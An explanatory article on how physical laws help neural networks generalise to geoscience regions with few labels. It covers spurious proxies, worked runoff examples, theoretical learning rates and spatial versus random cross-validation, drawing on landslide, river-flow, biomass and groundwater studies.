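# How physical constraints help neural networks generalise to regions with few labels

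## Why a network that fits one region can fail in another

Physics-informed machine learning combines neural networks, which find patterns in data, with known physical laws. Geoscientists apply it to river flow, landslides, glaciers, groundwater and ore deposits, where measurements are scarce and unevenly spread. A network learns from examples that each carry a label, which is a measured value of what the network must predict, such as a river's flow on one day or the site of a past landslide. The labels come from a training region, but people then use the network in a target region, which may have few labels or none. A network that predicts very well in its training region can do badly in the target region.

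A mountain range might have wet, weak soil on its high slopes and firm ground lower down. Most landslides there start high up, so a network trained on elevation and past landslides learns to predict them on high ground. In another range, where the ridges are dry rock and the slopes below are wet, the same network marks the ridges as dangerous and misses the wet slopes, because elevation no longer indicates where the soil is weak.

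That example is invented, but in *Landslide susceptibility mapping using physics-guided machine learning*, Pei and Qiu (2024) found a similar problem in the Colorado Front Range, with slope angle in place of elevation. They trained a small network on nine mapped quantities at 1,350 sites where soil had given way in a September 2013 storm and as many where it had held. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen landslide site above a randomly chosen safe one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With training and test sites mixed at random, the AUC was 0.932. When they held back one ecoregion at a time (an area of similar terrain, climate and vegetation), the average AUC fell to 0.805, and the AUC in the rocky alpine zone was 0.580. The network's map showed high risk across the steep western mountains, where there is little soil to slide. Pei and Qiu attribute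 this to the heavy weight the network put on slope, which was a good predictor in the east, where most of the data lay. The alpine figure is based on only 28 landslides, so its second decimal place isn't meaningful, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

### How training works

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Here, it takes a site's slope, elevation, vegetation and other inputs and calculates the probability of a landslide. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a site that slid has a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave it. That loss is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and 2.3 if p was 0.1. A training program works out which way to change each weight to lower the average loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats. Pei and Qiu's program went through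 the data 50 times, adjusting the weights after every 16 sites.

Only outputs and labels enter this loss, so two networks that give the same outputs at the training sites have the same loss, however they arrive at them. A toy model makes the consequence plain. Let wetness W and elevation E each be 0 or 1, and let the model compute a score

aW + bE − 2,

which a standard function turns into a probability: a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. In the training region every high site is wet and every low site is dry. W therefore equals E everywhere, and the loss depends only on the sum a + b. A model that uses wetness alone (a = 4, b = 0) fits exactly as well as one that uses elevation alone (a = 0, b = 4). At a high, dry site in the target region, the wetness model gives a probability of 0.12 and the elevation model gives 0.88. If training starts with both weights at zero,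 it moves them in step, and at a = b = 2 the model gives 0.5 there, which is no use to anyone. Ten thousand more labels from the training region would not help, because W equals E in all of them.

Predicting real landslides is harder than the toy problem because wetness and soil strength are usually not among a model's inputs. Dahal and Lombardo (2024), in *Towards physics-informed neural networks for landslide prediction*, attribute the success of data-driven landslide models to proxy variables, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for unmeasured causes. They say models rely on proxies because measuring soil strength over a broad landscape costs too much. Ozeki, Rizk and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, make the same complaint about underground water. In Dahal and Lombardo's model of landslides after the 2015 Gorkha earthquake in Nepal, a satellite index of greenness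 stands in for the strength of roots, and three months of rainfall stands in for the wetness of the slope.

Proxies can be useful. Wang, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy Consistency Loss for Grounded Fusion*, use plentiful proxy data to improve maps of air quality and poverty where labels are few. But a proxy can mislead a network when its link to the cause is local. A spurious correlation is a relation between an input and the label that holds in the training data but not in the target region. In the invented mountains, elevation is both a proxy and the source of a spurious correlation. In the extreme case, an input can serve as a site identifier, which lets the network recognise a place and reproduce its past behaviour.

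### When the region changes

A region's data distribution describes which inputs occur there, how often, and with which labels. It can differ between regions in two ways. Sometimes the inputs take values that were rare in the training data, as in Colorado, where the alpine sites differ markedly from the rest on the nine mapped quantities. The network must then extrapolate, and the training labels do little to constrain its predictions. In other cases the inputs resemble the training data but go with a different outcome. *Meta-learning an Intermediate Representation for Few-shot Block-wise Prediction of Landslide Susceptibility* (2021) gives the example of two areas, one where landslides depend strongly on slope and one where they do not. Identical inputs should then lead to a landslide in one area and none in the other, and no single function of those inputs can predict both. The likely cause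 is a missing input, such as rock type or rainfall.

Halter, Stähli and colleagues (2026), in *How hidden variables limit the performance of shallow landslide susceptibility models*, trained a random forest on about 24,000 landslides in the Swiss canton of Bern. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. It is not a neural network, but it can also rely on proxies instead of causes. The researchers included elevation to represent the effect of climate on soil and vegetation. When they held out each of seven parts of the canton in turn, the AUC averaged 0.89. On 734 field-checked landslides in eight separate areas it was 0.74, averaging 0.80 in the areas inside the canton and 0.70 in those outside it.

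Halter and colleagues then reselected the inputs, keeping the set that scored best on the eight test areas. This removed elevation, the geological classes and several of the climate maps, and raised the AUC to 0.79. That figure is optimistic because the test areas had helped to pick the inputs. The discarded inputs describe a region broadly, and Halter and colleagues conclude that their relation to the hidden soil conditions did not carry over from Bern. The field records offer some support for this. The model predicted lower risk for landslides in thin, poorly developed soils than for those in well-developed soils, and no input map captured this difference in soil well. However, the soil records explained only a small part of the variation in predicted risk.

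### Few labels, and in clusters

With few labels, many different formulas fit, and most of them are wrong somewhere. The problem is worse when the labels are clustered. In Colorado, 976 of the 1,350 landslides were in a single ecoregion, a belt of mid-elevation forest. The alpine landslides and their matching safe sites made up 2% of the data, so a network trained on everything could get the alpine zone badly wrong with little effect on its average loss. Some regions have no landslide labels at all. *Leveraging Physics Anomaly Knowledge and Conditional Contrastive Learning for Region-Agnostic Landslide Prediction* (Ozeki and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports such regions in Japan, where a network can reach a low loss by predicting "safe" every day.

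Clustered labels also repeat much of the same information. Sites on the same hillside share soil, weather and often the same outcome, so a hundred landslides there provide much less information than a hundred spread across a mountain range. Building damage after disasters presents the same problem. As *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains, neighbouring buildings usually belong to the same class, so a network that relies on the surroundings does well on average but fails on the exceptions. In the experiments of *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026), the number of buildings in an image tile and summary statistics of the disaster could predict damage. Random splits of the data did not reveal this, and high accuracy on familiar disasters did not guarantee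 high accuracy on new ones.

Geoscience is especially prone to this problem because its labels come from places where people had a reason to look. River gauges are mostly in richer countries and on large rivers that flow all year. Companies drill where they already expect ore. Mapped landslides are concentrated along roads. *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin* (Steger, Mair and colleagues, 2020) examines an inventory from South Tyrol, in northern Italy, of 1,928 landslides that the road service or the geological office had been called out to. Landslides on remote slopes that damaged nothing mostly went unrecorded.

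A model that ignored how the landslides were recorded had an AUC of 0.87, according to the slides for *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin*. Its most influential inputs were distance to roads and paths, elevation, and slope. When Steger's team removed every effect they attributed to record-keeping, the AUC fell to 0.59. Elevation was especially hard to handle because it affects both where slopes fail and where repair crews are sent. Testing on separate parts of the province did not reveal the problem (the AUC was still 0.86), because the same recording habits applied throughout. The team eventually kept the bias on purpose and relabelled the map as a forecast of where crews would have to go, which it predicted well.

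### What "physics-informed" covers, and how to score a model

People use "physics-informed" for at least three things. A physical law can be added to the loss as a penalty that grows when predictions break it. It can be part of the model's structure, as when a network estimates soil strength and a standard equation turns that into a landslide prediction. Or a physical simulation can produce examples for the network to learn from. But Dahal and Lombardo object to the label for an earlier model in which a slope-stability program had only helped to pick the safe training sites, since no law entered the network itself.

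The usual model of river flow without any physics is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a time series, such as daily weather, one step at a time. Its weights determine what its internal memory keeps, adds and drops at each step.

Hydrologists score simulated flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared differences between the observed flows and their average. If the observed flows are 1, 2 and 3 and the simulated flows are 1, 2 and 2, the squared errors sum to 1 and the squared differences from the average sum to 2, so the NSE is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A perfect simulation has an NSE of 1, and always predicting the average observed flow has an NSE of 0. The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) combines the correlation between simulated and observed flow, the ratio of their variability and the ratio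 of their averages. A perfect simulation also has a KGE of 1, but always predicting the average gives a KGE of about −0.41, so equal NSE and KGE scores do not mean the same thing.

AUC can be misleading when events are rare. Suppose a record of 10,000 days contains ten landslides, and a model ranks 100 safe days above all ten. Its AUC is 0.99, yet anyone acting on its warnings would face 100 false alarms before the first real one. Its PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are real) against recall (the share of real events that raise an alarm), is only about 0.05. Ozeki and Yamaguchi chose PR-AUC for Japan for this reason. Guessing scores 0.5 on AUC, but its PR-AUC is about the share of events in the data, so PR-AUC values from regions with different landslide rates are not directly comparable.

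Pei and Qiu also tested a textbook slope-stability formula in Colorado that needs no landslide labels. The network scored higher than the formula on the random split (0.932 to 0.885), but the formula scored higher on held-out ecoregions (0.856 to 0.805). However, they used earlier fieldwork in the same mountains to help set the formula's soil constants, and a region without labels will often lack that knowledge too.

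## How a physical constraint narrows what a network can learn

In the toy landslide model, wetness and elevation explained the training labels equally well, and more labels from the same region could not distinguish between them. A physical law sometimes can, because it applies even in places nobody has measured. It rules out some of the functions that fit the labels, and the predictions of the remaining functions differ less outside the training region. A law also tends to hold in both the training region and the new one, while the link between a proxy and its cause may hold in only one. A runoff example small enough to work by hand shows both effects and their limits.

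### Rain, height and runoff

Suppose that half of the rain falling on any river basin runs off into the river, so that Q = 0.5P, where Q is runoff and P is rain in the same units. A model has to learn this from three basins with 2, 4 and 6 units of rain. Their heights h are 1, 2 and 3, because the higher basins in this region are wetter, and their measured runoff is 1, 2 and 3. The model is

Q = aP + bh.

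Since P = 2h in all three basins, the model predicts (2a + b)h. The measured runoff is h, so every pair of weights with 2a + b = 1 fits perfectly.

One dry, high basin in the target region has P = 1, h = 4 and a true runoff of 0.5. Substituting b = 1 − 2a gives a predicted runoff of 4 − 7a, which can be any number, depending on a. All the fits in this table match the training basins exactly.

| Fit | a | b | Prediction at the dry, high basin |
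|---|---|---|---|
| Height alone | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Smallest weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Smallest weights that obey Q ≤ P at this basin | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Rain alone (the truth) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training started from a = 1, b = 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Which of these fits training reaches depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step way of adjusting weights, changes a twice as much as b at every step, because rain is twice height in every example. If both weights start at zero, it ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the fit with the smallest a² + b². That fit predicts 1.2 units of runoff from 1 unit of rain. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, it ends at a fit that predicts negative runoff.

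Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2025), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, proved a general version of this for linear models. If A is the true map from inputs to outputs, W⁰ the starting weights and U the directions in which the training inputs vary, gradient descent converges to

W = AUUᵀ + W⁰(I − UUᵀ).

The first term is the part of the truth that the training data cover. The second term is the initial weights, restricted to the directions the data don't cover. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula.

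### Ruling out the fits that break the law

Over a long enough period, a basin fed only by rain cannot discharge more water than fell on it. Meltwater from a shrinking glacier would break this rule, so the constraint has to suit the basin. Imposing Q ≤ P at the dry, high basin means 4 − 7a ≤ 1, or a ≥ 3/7. The smallest-weight fit that satisfies this is a = 3/7 and b = 1/7 (about 0.43 and 0.14). It predicts 1.0 for that basin, which satisfies the constraint but is still twice the true value.

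Runoff also cannot be negative, which requires a ≤ 4/7. With both bounds, the remaining fits predict between 0 and 1 at this basin. Without them, fits to the same labels could predict any value there.

The bounds narrowed the possible fits at a basin with no runoff measurement. They would have ruled out nothing at the three training basins, where every fit predicts runoff equal to half the rain and so already obeys them. To impose the bounds elsewhere, a modeller needs only the rain and the height, which maps provide for places without a river gauge. Constraints are attractive where labels are few because applying the law at another place takes some computing instead of the fieldwork needed for another label.

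How much the bound helps depends on where it is imposed. At a basin with P = 1 and h = 2, the smallest-weight fit predicts 0.8 against a true 0.5, but the bound allows 0.8, so imposing it there changes nothing. At a basin with P = 1 and h = 10, the same fit predicts 2.4. Imposing Q ≤ P there raises a to 9/19, about 0.47, and lowers the prediction at the original dry, high basin to 0.68. At a basin with no rain, the bound becomes 0 ≤ 4b ≤ 0, which forces b = 0 and a = 0.5 and so recovers the true relation. A constraint helps only so far as the spurious relation violates it, and the violations are largest where the target region differs most from the training region. A real network is much more flexible than this two-weight model, so it can obey the bound everywhere the modeller imposed it and still rely on height in between.

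Some experimental evidence supports enforcing the physics beyond the training data. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) covers networks trained on three differential equations, with a penalty for violating the equation. The largest violations were in a validation region outside the training data, mostly near its edge. Retraining on a small number of the points with these violations helped cut the extrapolation error by 40% on average. The method also changed the networks' activation functions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra physics points alone.

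### Building the law into the model

Instead of bounding the prediction, a modeller can write the model as

Q = cP,

and let a network compute c, the share of rain that runs off, from height. A standard output function keeps c between 0 and 1. In training, runoff is half of rain at every height, so the labels require c = 0.5 at h = 1, 2 and 3. If the network extends that constant to h = 4, it predicts 0.5 at the dry, high basin, which is correct.

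The possible predictions at that basin are the same as before, since a c between 0 and 1 allows any runoff between 0 and 1, but the network now has a different relation to learn. Runoff rose with height in the training region, but runoff divided by rain did not, so height no longer helps the network fit the training data. The new structure therefore removes the spurious correlation, whereas the bound only limited the error it could cause.

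The constraint removed the spurious correlation only because the example is so simple. A flexible network could predict c = 0.5 at the three training heights and c = 0.9 at h = 4, and no label would contradict it. If the soils in the training region had been thinner higher up, so that the three basins shed 30%, 40% and 50% of their rain, the network would learn that the share rises with height. It might then predict 60% at h = 4, in a region where the high ground could have deep soil. The learned c would then carry the spurious correlation, even though the network satisfies the constraint.

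### Why a law may hold where a proxy fails

In the example, runoff depends on rain in the same way everywhere. Its relation to height changes: runoff equals height in the training region and is one eighth of height at the dry, high basin. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a statistical method on this difference. They take data from several environments, such as different experiments, and write the outcome as

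Y = g(X, ε),

where X is the full set of direct causes of Y, and ε is random noise independent of them. The causes may follow any distribution in each environment. The function g and the distribution of the noise stay the same, provided that whatever changed between environments did not act on Y directly. The relation between an outcome and all its direct causes is then invariant. A relation to indirect causes, or to only some of the direct ones, need not be.

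Their method reverses this reasoning. It searches for sets of inputs whose relation to Y does not detectably change between environments, and treats the inputs common to all such sets as causes of Y. In gene-knockout data, for example, one gene's activity varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes, but its relation to a second gene's activity stayed much the same, so the second gene remained a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

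That search needs labels from more than one environment, which a region without labels cannot supply. Physics can fill the gap, because centuries of experiments have tested conservation of mass and the balance of forces on a slope in a great many environments. A modeller who builds in such a law relies on that evidence. The link between height and rain has no comparable support. *Theory-guided Data Science* (Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues, 2016) describes Google Flu Trends, a well-known case of a relation that did not last. The system estimated flu-related doctor visits from the search terms most correlated with them. It did well at first, but in later years it overestimated the visits by more than a factor of two.

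The invariance argument applies to Q ≤ P, which holds in every rain-fed basin over a long enough period, but not to Q = 0.5P, which holds everywhere only because the example assumes it. The share of rain that runs off depends on soil, vegetation and climate, and parameters like this often have to be estimated again in each region, even when the law itself holds. If soil is missing from the inputs, X is not the full set of direct causes, and the relation between rain and runoff can shift from one region to the next. The landslide model from Bern had the same problem with soil conditions that none of its maps captured.

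Physical knowledge can also help a modeller choose quantities that behave similarly in different places. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) applies this idea to models of the atmosphere that must work in a warmer climate. Inputs such as temperature and specific humidity take very different values as the climate changes. The paper converts them into quantities whose distributions change little, and the resulting networks performed better when the climate changed. Dividing runoff by rain in the toy example applies the same idea on a small scale.

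### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's average squared error at a site into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Networks trained on different samples of labels will make different predictions at the site. Variance is the average squared distance of those predictions from their mean, and bias is the gap between that mean and the truth. Noise comes from the measurements, and no model can remove it. Flexible models tend to have low bias and high variance, while rigid models tend to have high bias and low variance.

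If three networks predict −0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 for the dry, high basin, their mean equals the true value of 0.5, so the bias is zero, and the variance is 0.33. Clipping the predictions to the physically possible range of 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The bias is still zero, but the variance falls by roughly half, to 0.17.

The main argument Karpatne's team makes for using theory in data science is that discarding models that contradict known science lowers variance and probably leaves bias unchanged. They contrast this with the usual remedy for overfitting, a simpler model, which lowers variance but increases bias. *Machine Learning for the Geosciences* (2017) repeats the argument for a field where it may matter most, because scarce training data make variance high.

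The benefit of a constraint depends on the law being right. Suppose a glacier feeds the basin, its true runoff is 1.5 units for 1 unit of rain, and three networks predict 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2. Their squared errors average 0.33. Clipping the predictions so that runoff cannot exceed rain (Q ≤ P) turns them into 0.8, 1 and 1. The mean is now 0.57 too low and the squared errors still average 0.33, because the constraint has replaced most of the variance with bias. With more labels, the unconstrained networks would scatter less, but the clipped ones could still never predict more than 1.

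### How much faster a network can learn

Mathematicians have quantified the gain from physical constraints, mostly for models simpler than neural networks. In *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024) studied regression with a loss of three terms: the mean squared error on n labels, a penalty on rough functions, and a penalty on the squared violation of a differential equation over the whole domain. They proved that minimising this loss is a kernel method, so the fitted function is a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the training points. They then used existing theory to work out how fast the error shrinks as n grows.

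One worked case has a single input and the simplest possible law, that the function's slope is zero. When the law holds exactly, the squared error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. When it holds only roughly, the error shrinks like n^(−2/3) multiplied by the size of the violation, and n^(−2/3) is also the best possible rate without the law. A thousand times more labels would cut the error about a thousandfold with an exact law and a hundredfold otherwise. In simulations with 10 to 10,000 labels, the error fell as n^(−1.02) when the true function was the constant 1, which obeys the law exactly, and as n^(−0.77) when it was 1 + 0.1|x|, which obeys it only roughly.

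A function with zero slope is constant, so the exact case amounts to estimating an average. Doumèche's team call the assumption strong and offer the case as an illustration. The general theorem requires a linear differential equation, a sufficiently smooth true function, independent labels, training inputs that are not concentrated on single points, noise without very heavy tails, and a large enough n. For other linear equations, it guarantees a rate at least as good as learning without physics, but any improvement must be worked out for each equation.

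Marcondes (2025), in *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method*, considers a model that is a weighted sum of q fixed functions and has k independent directions left once it must satisfy a linear equation. If the law is exact, the constraint improves the error bound from the order of √(q/n) to √(k/n), where n is the number of labels. For example, polynomials in position and time with powers up to 9 in each have 100 coefficients, and the heat equation leaves only 10 of them free. The error bound falls by a factor of √10, about 3.2, as it would with ten times as many labels. Marcondes also shows that a penalty gives the same bound as a hard constraint if the law is exact and the penalty's weight exceeds an explicit threshold.

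However, the proof requires at least 1,024 labels for every coefficient, which means more than 100,000 in the polynomial example. The gain may well appear with many fewer labels, but a valley with 50 mapped landslides has far too few for the theorem to apply.

Other work relaxes some of these conditions. *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (Koshizuka and Sato, 2025) extends the counting argument to nonlinear equations, where the functions that obey the law form a curved surface instead of a flat one. Its error bound depends mainly on the dimension of that surface and very little on the number of weights. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) drops the requirement that labels be independent and finds that a correct law still gives the fast rate.

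Labels and physical information can come from different regions. Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026) cover this case in *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, with n labelled points and m points that carry only physical information. The error falls as m grows, up to a threshold beyond which more physics points do not improve the rate. When the physical information is the slope of the function in every direction, the threshold is more than n², so with 100 labels it would be over 10,000 physics points. Beyond the threshold, the model is limited by the part of the function that the law does not determine. For instance, knowing the slope of a water table everywhere leaves its height unknown until it is measured in a well.

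### What a wrong law costs

All these fast rates assume that the law is exact. Marcondes also considers inexact laws, comparing how much the best model in the class violates the law with how much the least-violating model does. The penalty improves the bound only while this excess violation, in squared units, is smaller than something of order 1/n, where n is the number of labels. With ten times as many labels, the excess must be about ten times smaller for the law to be worth including. A roughly correct law can therefore help when labels are few, but if its error is fixed, it will stop helping at some point as labels accumulate. Its weight must then shrink towards zero, or the model will never converge to the truth.

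The weight on the physical constraint is hard to choose because the best value depends on how wrong the law is, which nobody knows in advance. Doumèche's team suggest cross-validation, which means trying several weights and keeping the one that gives the best predictions of held-back labels. But those labels come from the training region, so they only show how wrong the law is there. A modeller with no labels in the target region cannot check whether the weight suits that region.

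Even a correct law introduces some error into what is learned if the computer solves it only approximately. Queiruga's team estimated one physical coefficient by fitting a standard equation whose derivatives they approximated on a grid. They proved that the estimate can settle on a wrong value even with unlimited, noise-free data, and that the size of the error depends on the grid spacing and the order of the approximation. Richer training functions made the estimate worse, because the fit adjusted the coefficient to compensate for the approximation errors. Physics-informed networks that estimated the same coefficient showed the same trend.

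### Why faster learning does not guarantee transfer

The error in Doumèche's theorem is an average over the distribution that the training inputs came from, so errors at places outside that distribution don't affect it. In the rain example, the fit Q = 0.4P + 0.2h has zero error by this measure, but it predicts more than twice the true runoff at the dry, high basin. A model's error by this measure could therefore fall at the fastest possible rate while its predictions in the target region remained wrong.

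Brogat-Motte's team come closer to the problem, since their physics points can lie in a region without labels. But they guarantee only that predictions converge to the true values where there are labels, and to obeying the physical law where there are physics points. In a target region with only physics points, the model may therefore obey the law but still be wrong, as it was in the dry, high basin under the bound.

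Koshizuka and Sato bound the error in the weights themselves. This would show that a linear model generalises to new regions, since one with the right weights is right everywhere. However, they assume that any change in the weights noticeably changes the predictions at the training points. In the rain example, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 changes no training prediction, so the assumption fails. The same happens whenever two inputs are perfectly correlated, and when they are almost perfectly correlated the bound becomes very loose. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the spurious correlations that cause models to fail in new regions.

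Queiruga's team built 25 datasets of 10,000 examples each from one simple equation, using a different family of functions (polynomials, sines, cosines and piecewise straight lines) as the forcing in each. They trained models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the other 24. Simple linear models did well on families contained in the training family and badly on the rest, where the error could be more than 100 million times the training error. A physics-informed DeepONet, which had the equation in its loss, failed in much the same pattern as the version without physics and had a higher training error.

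Some laws determine the answer where there are no labels. Bona-Pellissier, Meanti and colleagues (2026) prove in *PIKS* that a kernel method with a linear law converges to the true function as labels and physics points accumulate, even when the true function is rougher than the method assumes. One of their settings has labels only on the boundary of a domain and an equation that holds inside it. Groundwater is a simple example. In a narrow aquifer of uniform rock, with steady flow and no water entering along the way, the water level falls in a straight line between two wells. If the wells read 10 and 6 metres, the level halfway between them is 8 metres, which can be calculated without drilling there.

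The equation determined the level between the wells in that case, but only by assuming the rock was uniform. If the half nearer the first well conducts water three times as easily as the other half, the level drops by 1 metre across the first half and by 3 metres across the second. The level midway is then 9 metres, and more readings from the two wells would not show that the assumption was wrong.

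## Testing a model on a region it has not seen

A modeller with no labels in the target region cannot measure how well a model predicts there. The nearest substitute is to keep a labelled region out of training and score the model on it. The modeller should choose this test before building anything, because later decisions, such as which inputs to keep, how large to make the network and how heavily to weight a physical law, tend to favour whatever scores well on it. For example, once Halter's team had used their eight test areas to choose inputs for predicting landslides, those areas no longer counted as unseen.

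### Three ways to hold data back

A random split assigns labels to training or testing at random. Modellers often repeat this through k-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the labels at random into k groups, called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. For river flow they usually hold back whole years at the same basins, because a randomly chosen test day would have the days before and after it in the training set.

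A held-out-basin test, which hydrologists call PUB (prediction in ungauged basins), keeps randomly chosen basins out of training. A held-out-region test, or PUR (prediction in ungauged regions), keeps out every basin in a region. River-flow models generally score lower on PUR than on PUB.

| Test | Nearest training labels | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Next door, or at the same basin in other years | The model can fill gaps in its own data |
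| Held-out-basin test | Often in the next valley | The model can predict an unmeasured basin in a measured region |
| Held-out-region test | Beyond the region's border | The model can predict an unmeasured region, if that region is no more unusual than the ones tested |

If a dataset has ten regions of ten basins each and a modeller holds back 20 basins at random, then on average about seven of the other nine basins in a held-back basin's region are still in training. Nearby basins share rain, rock and soil, so a model that copied the most similar training basin would score well without learning anything that applies elsewhere. This is spatial leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model through neighbouring places. Holding back two whole regions instead makes copying much less effective. Some leakage remains along the borders, but leaving a strip of basins there unused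 can reduce it.

### How far a random split can overstate skill

In the worst cases, leakage accounts for most of the score. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, mapped forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, across central Africa. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees to calculate biomass labels for about 60,000 one-kilometre squares, then trained a random forest on 36 satellite, climate and terrain inputs. With ten random folds, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass. When the team grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held out one cluster at a time, it explained only 14%. Its typical error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 82 for a model that always predicted the training average.

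Biomass was similar in squares up to about 120 km apart, so a randomly chosen test square nearly always had similar squares nearby in the training data. When Ploton's team removed the training data within 50 km of each test square, the model explained about 15% of the variation, and beyond 100 km it explained almost none. A random forest that received only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one with 36 inputs. The team also trained a model to predict a square's position from the satellite and environmental inputs. Its typical error was only about 25 km, so the inputs together worked as a site identifier, whatever they meant physically.

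The effect is often milder than that. *Random Cross-Validation Produces Biased Assessment of Machine Learning Performance* (2025) compares seven kinds of model on 1,460 landslides in southern Peru. Random folds gave scores 6–18% higher than spatially separate ones. They also exaggerated the benefit of more labels, which could lead a modeller to collect more from the same area. One of the models, k-nearest neighbours, classifies a site by a vote of the k most similar training sites. With ten times as much training data, its AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 on random folds, but only from 0.80 to 0.83 on spatial ones.

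Rüther, Haualand and colleagues (2026) observe in *Spatial machine learning modelling reveals that soil indicators and tree type...* that most recent studies of shallow landslides still appear to use random cross-validation or no cross-validation.

A random split can inflate some models' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. This is more likely when one model relies on neighbours and another relies on physics. In Colorado, the slope-stability formula did worse than the network on the random split but better on held-out ecoregions. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), which covers fine-particle air pollution, all the models drew on nearby sensors. Holding out whole blocks of sensors raised every model's errors but did not change the ranking.

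### When a spatial test is too harsh

Some statisticians reject spatial folds as a way to judge maps. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) took a complete biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate the exact error of any model's predictions. They drew 500 labels from the map, trained a random forest, estimated its error by several methods, and repeated the procedure 500 times. Random folds gave almost the right error when the labels were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when the labels were clustered. Spatial folds overestimated the error in every case, and a variant that discarded all training data within 350 km of the test point overestimated it severely.

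If labels cover the whole map, a test that removes the labels near each test point is harder than the model's actual task, because every place on the map has a label fairly close by. Wadoux's team recommend collecting new test labels by probability sampling, in which every place has a known chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, but it requires fieldwork in a target region without labels.

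Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, reran the simulation and added a case in which the labels came from one area and the predictions were for another. In that case, random folds and spatial folds both underestimated the true error, as did folds chosen so that the distances between test and training points matched those between the new area and the training points. The new area contained input values that the training area lacked, and no way of splitting the training labels could reproduce them. The criticism that spatial cross-validation is too pessimistic therefore applies to filling gaps in a map. For a new region, the error measured on held-out regions is more likely to be too low.

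Linnenbrink's team advise modellers to match the cross-validation folds to the prediction task, and to trust a score only where the inputs resemble the training inputs. The second check can only compare inputs the modeller has, so it would not have flagged the thin soils around Bern that none of the maps recorded.

### CAMELS and the problem of basin attributes

Much of the evidence on river flow comes from the CAMELS dataset (Catchment Attributes and Meteorology for Large-sample Studies), which covers 671 basins in the contiguous United States that people have altered little. *The CAMELS data set* (Addor, Newman and colleagues, 2017) added descriptions of each basin's topography, climate, streamflow, land cover, soil and geology to existing daily records of weather and flow. Many studies use the same 531 of these basins, which makes their scores easier to compare. But CAMELS provides little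 evidence about heavily dammed rivers, and a region held out from it is still in the same country, with the same kinds of maps and gauges.

An LSTM trained on many CAMELS basins usually receives daily weather data and the basin's attributes as constants. Modellers hope it learns, for instance, how clay soil changes a river's response to rain, and can then use a new basin's soil to predict its flow. However, two dozen constants also identify a basin uniquely. The network could store a separate response for each combination, which would improve its score in a test on the same basins in other years.

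### Replacing the attributes with random numbers

A modeller can find out which of these has happened by replacing the attributes with random numbers. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024) did this in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models for groundwater level prediction*, using weekly water levels from 108 wells across Germany. Every version of their network received a year of rainfall, temperature and humidity, along with a smooth seasonal curve. The versions differed in the constants used to describe each well. One had 18 environmental attributes, such as rock, soil and land cover, and another had nine statistics of the well's own past levels. Two controls had 18 or nine random whole numbers from 0 to 9 instead, and a fifth version had no constants.

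The team trained each version ten times from different starting weights and scored it on data from 2012–2015, both at wells in the training set and, by ten-fold cross-validation, at wells outside it. A coding error had given the held-out runs the constants of the wrong wells. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2025) fixed the error in a corrigendum. These are the corrected average NSE scores.

| Constants given to the network | Wells used in training | Held-out wells |
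|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental attributes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 18 random numbers | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Nine statistics of past levels | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Nine random numbers | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At wells it had trained on, the network did as well with 18 random numbers as with 18 real attributes, so it only needed a way to tell the wells apart. At held-out wells, it did worse with the environmental attributes than with no attributes. The environmental attributes beat the random numbers by 0.02, which is small compared with the spread between training runs (roughly 0.64 to 0.76 for the environmental version). Statistics of past water levels did help, but they can't be calculated for a place without a well.

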